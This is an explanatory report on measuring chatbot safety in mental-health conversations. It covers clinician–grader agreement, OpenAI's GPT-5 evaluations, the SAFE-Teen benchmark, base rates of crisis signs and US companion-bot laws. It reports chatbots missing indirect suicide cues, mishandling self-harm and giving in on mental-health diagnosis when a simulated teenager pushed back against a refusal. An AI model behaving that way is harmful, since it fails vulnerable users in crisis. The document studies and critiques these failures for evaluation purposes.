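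OpenAI reported better agreement in October 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies involving serious mental health situations and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This question is easier than rating eight qualities from 1 to 5, and the percentages are not corrected for chance. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians judged half the replies desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they judged 80% desirable.

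Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's automated grader found larger gains in some areas, such as emotional reliance, where it scored the new model at 97% compliance and the previous GPT-5 at 50%. The two results cannot be checked against each other because the clinicians and the grader compared the new model with different predecessors. OpenAI does not report how often its grader agreed with the clinicians.

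### SAFE-Teen's clinicians and its automated grader

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with a language model that played a teenager aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote the scenarios and helped to develop 22 safety criteria over 11 rounds of review. Some criteria forbid harmful acts, such as helping someone hide self-harm, while others require actions such as checking for immediate danger.

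To choose an automated grader, the researchers had ten clinicians review 30 of the conversations, with three clinicians for each. Before seeing the automated result, each clinician decided whether each criterion applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it.

| Comparison | Pairs of conversation and criterion | Exact agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three clinicians with one another | 658 | – | 0.55 |
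| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the clinicians' majority | 612 | 91% | 0.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with the clinicians' majority | 612 | 89% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, where the criterion applied | 58 | – | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, where the criterion applied | 53 | – | 0.51 |

The 91% agreement is less impressive than it looks because most criteria did not apply to most conversations, so a grader could often match the clinicians by answering "does not apply". An alpha of 0.63 and 91% agreement imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 76% agreement.

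Sonnet's figure also measures agreement with the clinicians' majority answer, which is steadier than any one clinician's, and leaves out the 46 pairs on which all three clinicians gave different answers. The difference between 0.63 and 0.55 therefore doesn't show that Sonnet was more reliable than a clinician. A fair test would compare Sonnet and a fourth clinician with the same majority.

Mock and colleagues chose Sonnet as their grader. The most relevant evidence for that choice is the alpha of 0.66 on the 58 pairs where both Sonnet and a majority of the clinicians marked a criterion as applicable. That is a small sample to support the grading of 32,555 conversations, and the researchers used the same 30 conversations to pick the better of two graders. They also revised the criteria after the reviews, so agreement might be higher or lower with the final version.

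The main results are still useful despite those limits. Chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without special instructions, and 24.9% when a prompt told them that the user was a teenager and how to respond safely. Grading errors are unlikely to explain a change that large, unless Sonnet graded the two sets of replies very differently. The prompt cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where these arose, and failed to respond properly to recent self-harm in close to 75%.

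In many of these failures, the reply leaves out something it should have included. For example, a kind answer that overlooks a hint of suicide contains no harmful text for a filter to detect. Llama Guard's first policy required a link to health resources, but only after the user had expressed an intent to harm themselves. Recognising an indirect hint requires judging the user's state of mind, which clinicians also find it hard to agree on.

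When the simulated teenager objected to a chatbot's refusal, failures on diagnosing mental health conditions rose by 11.8 percentage points without the special prompt and by 9.9 points with it. A grader given only the first refusal would have passed many of these conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a model that writes short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use later in the same conversation or in another one. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm that stretched over several conversations. The tests used conversations built to resemble high-risk situations, and OpenAI did not publish new figures on agreement between clinicians.

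### Estimating rare events

A developer also needs to know how often these situations come up. In October 2025, OpenAI published these estimates for ChatGPT:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three groups overlap because one person can show several signs.

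OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest will flag about 0.018% of messages, nearly double the true rate. A developer could correct the estimate by having clinicians check a sample of the flagged and unflagged messages. But the corrected figure would still be uncertain if the clinicians agreed only about three-quarters of the time, especially since even a few ordinary messages marked by mistake would outnumber the true cases.

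### Laws that require detection

Some US states now require companies to detect suicidal users but don't specify how accurate the detection must be. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count 12 states with laws on companion chatbots, three of which were already in force in September 2026. New York's law requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). California's SB 243 also requires referrals, and it requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). Neither law sets a minimum recall or a maximum rate of false alarms. Starting in July 2027, operators in California must report the number of crisis referrals they issue each year (California Board of Behavioral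 Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026). That number does not measure how many suicidal users a system missed or how many referrals were mistakes. Another California bill, AB 1988, would require detection to consider context and not just keywords. After a second sign of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop talking until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The bill had reached the state Senate by 21 May 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1988*, 2026).
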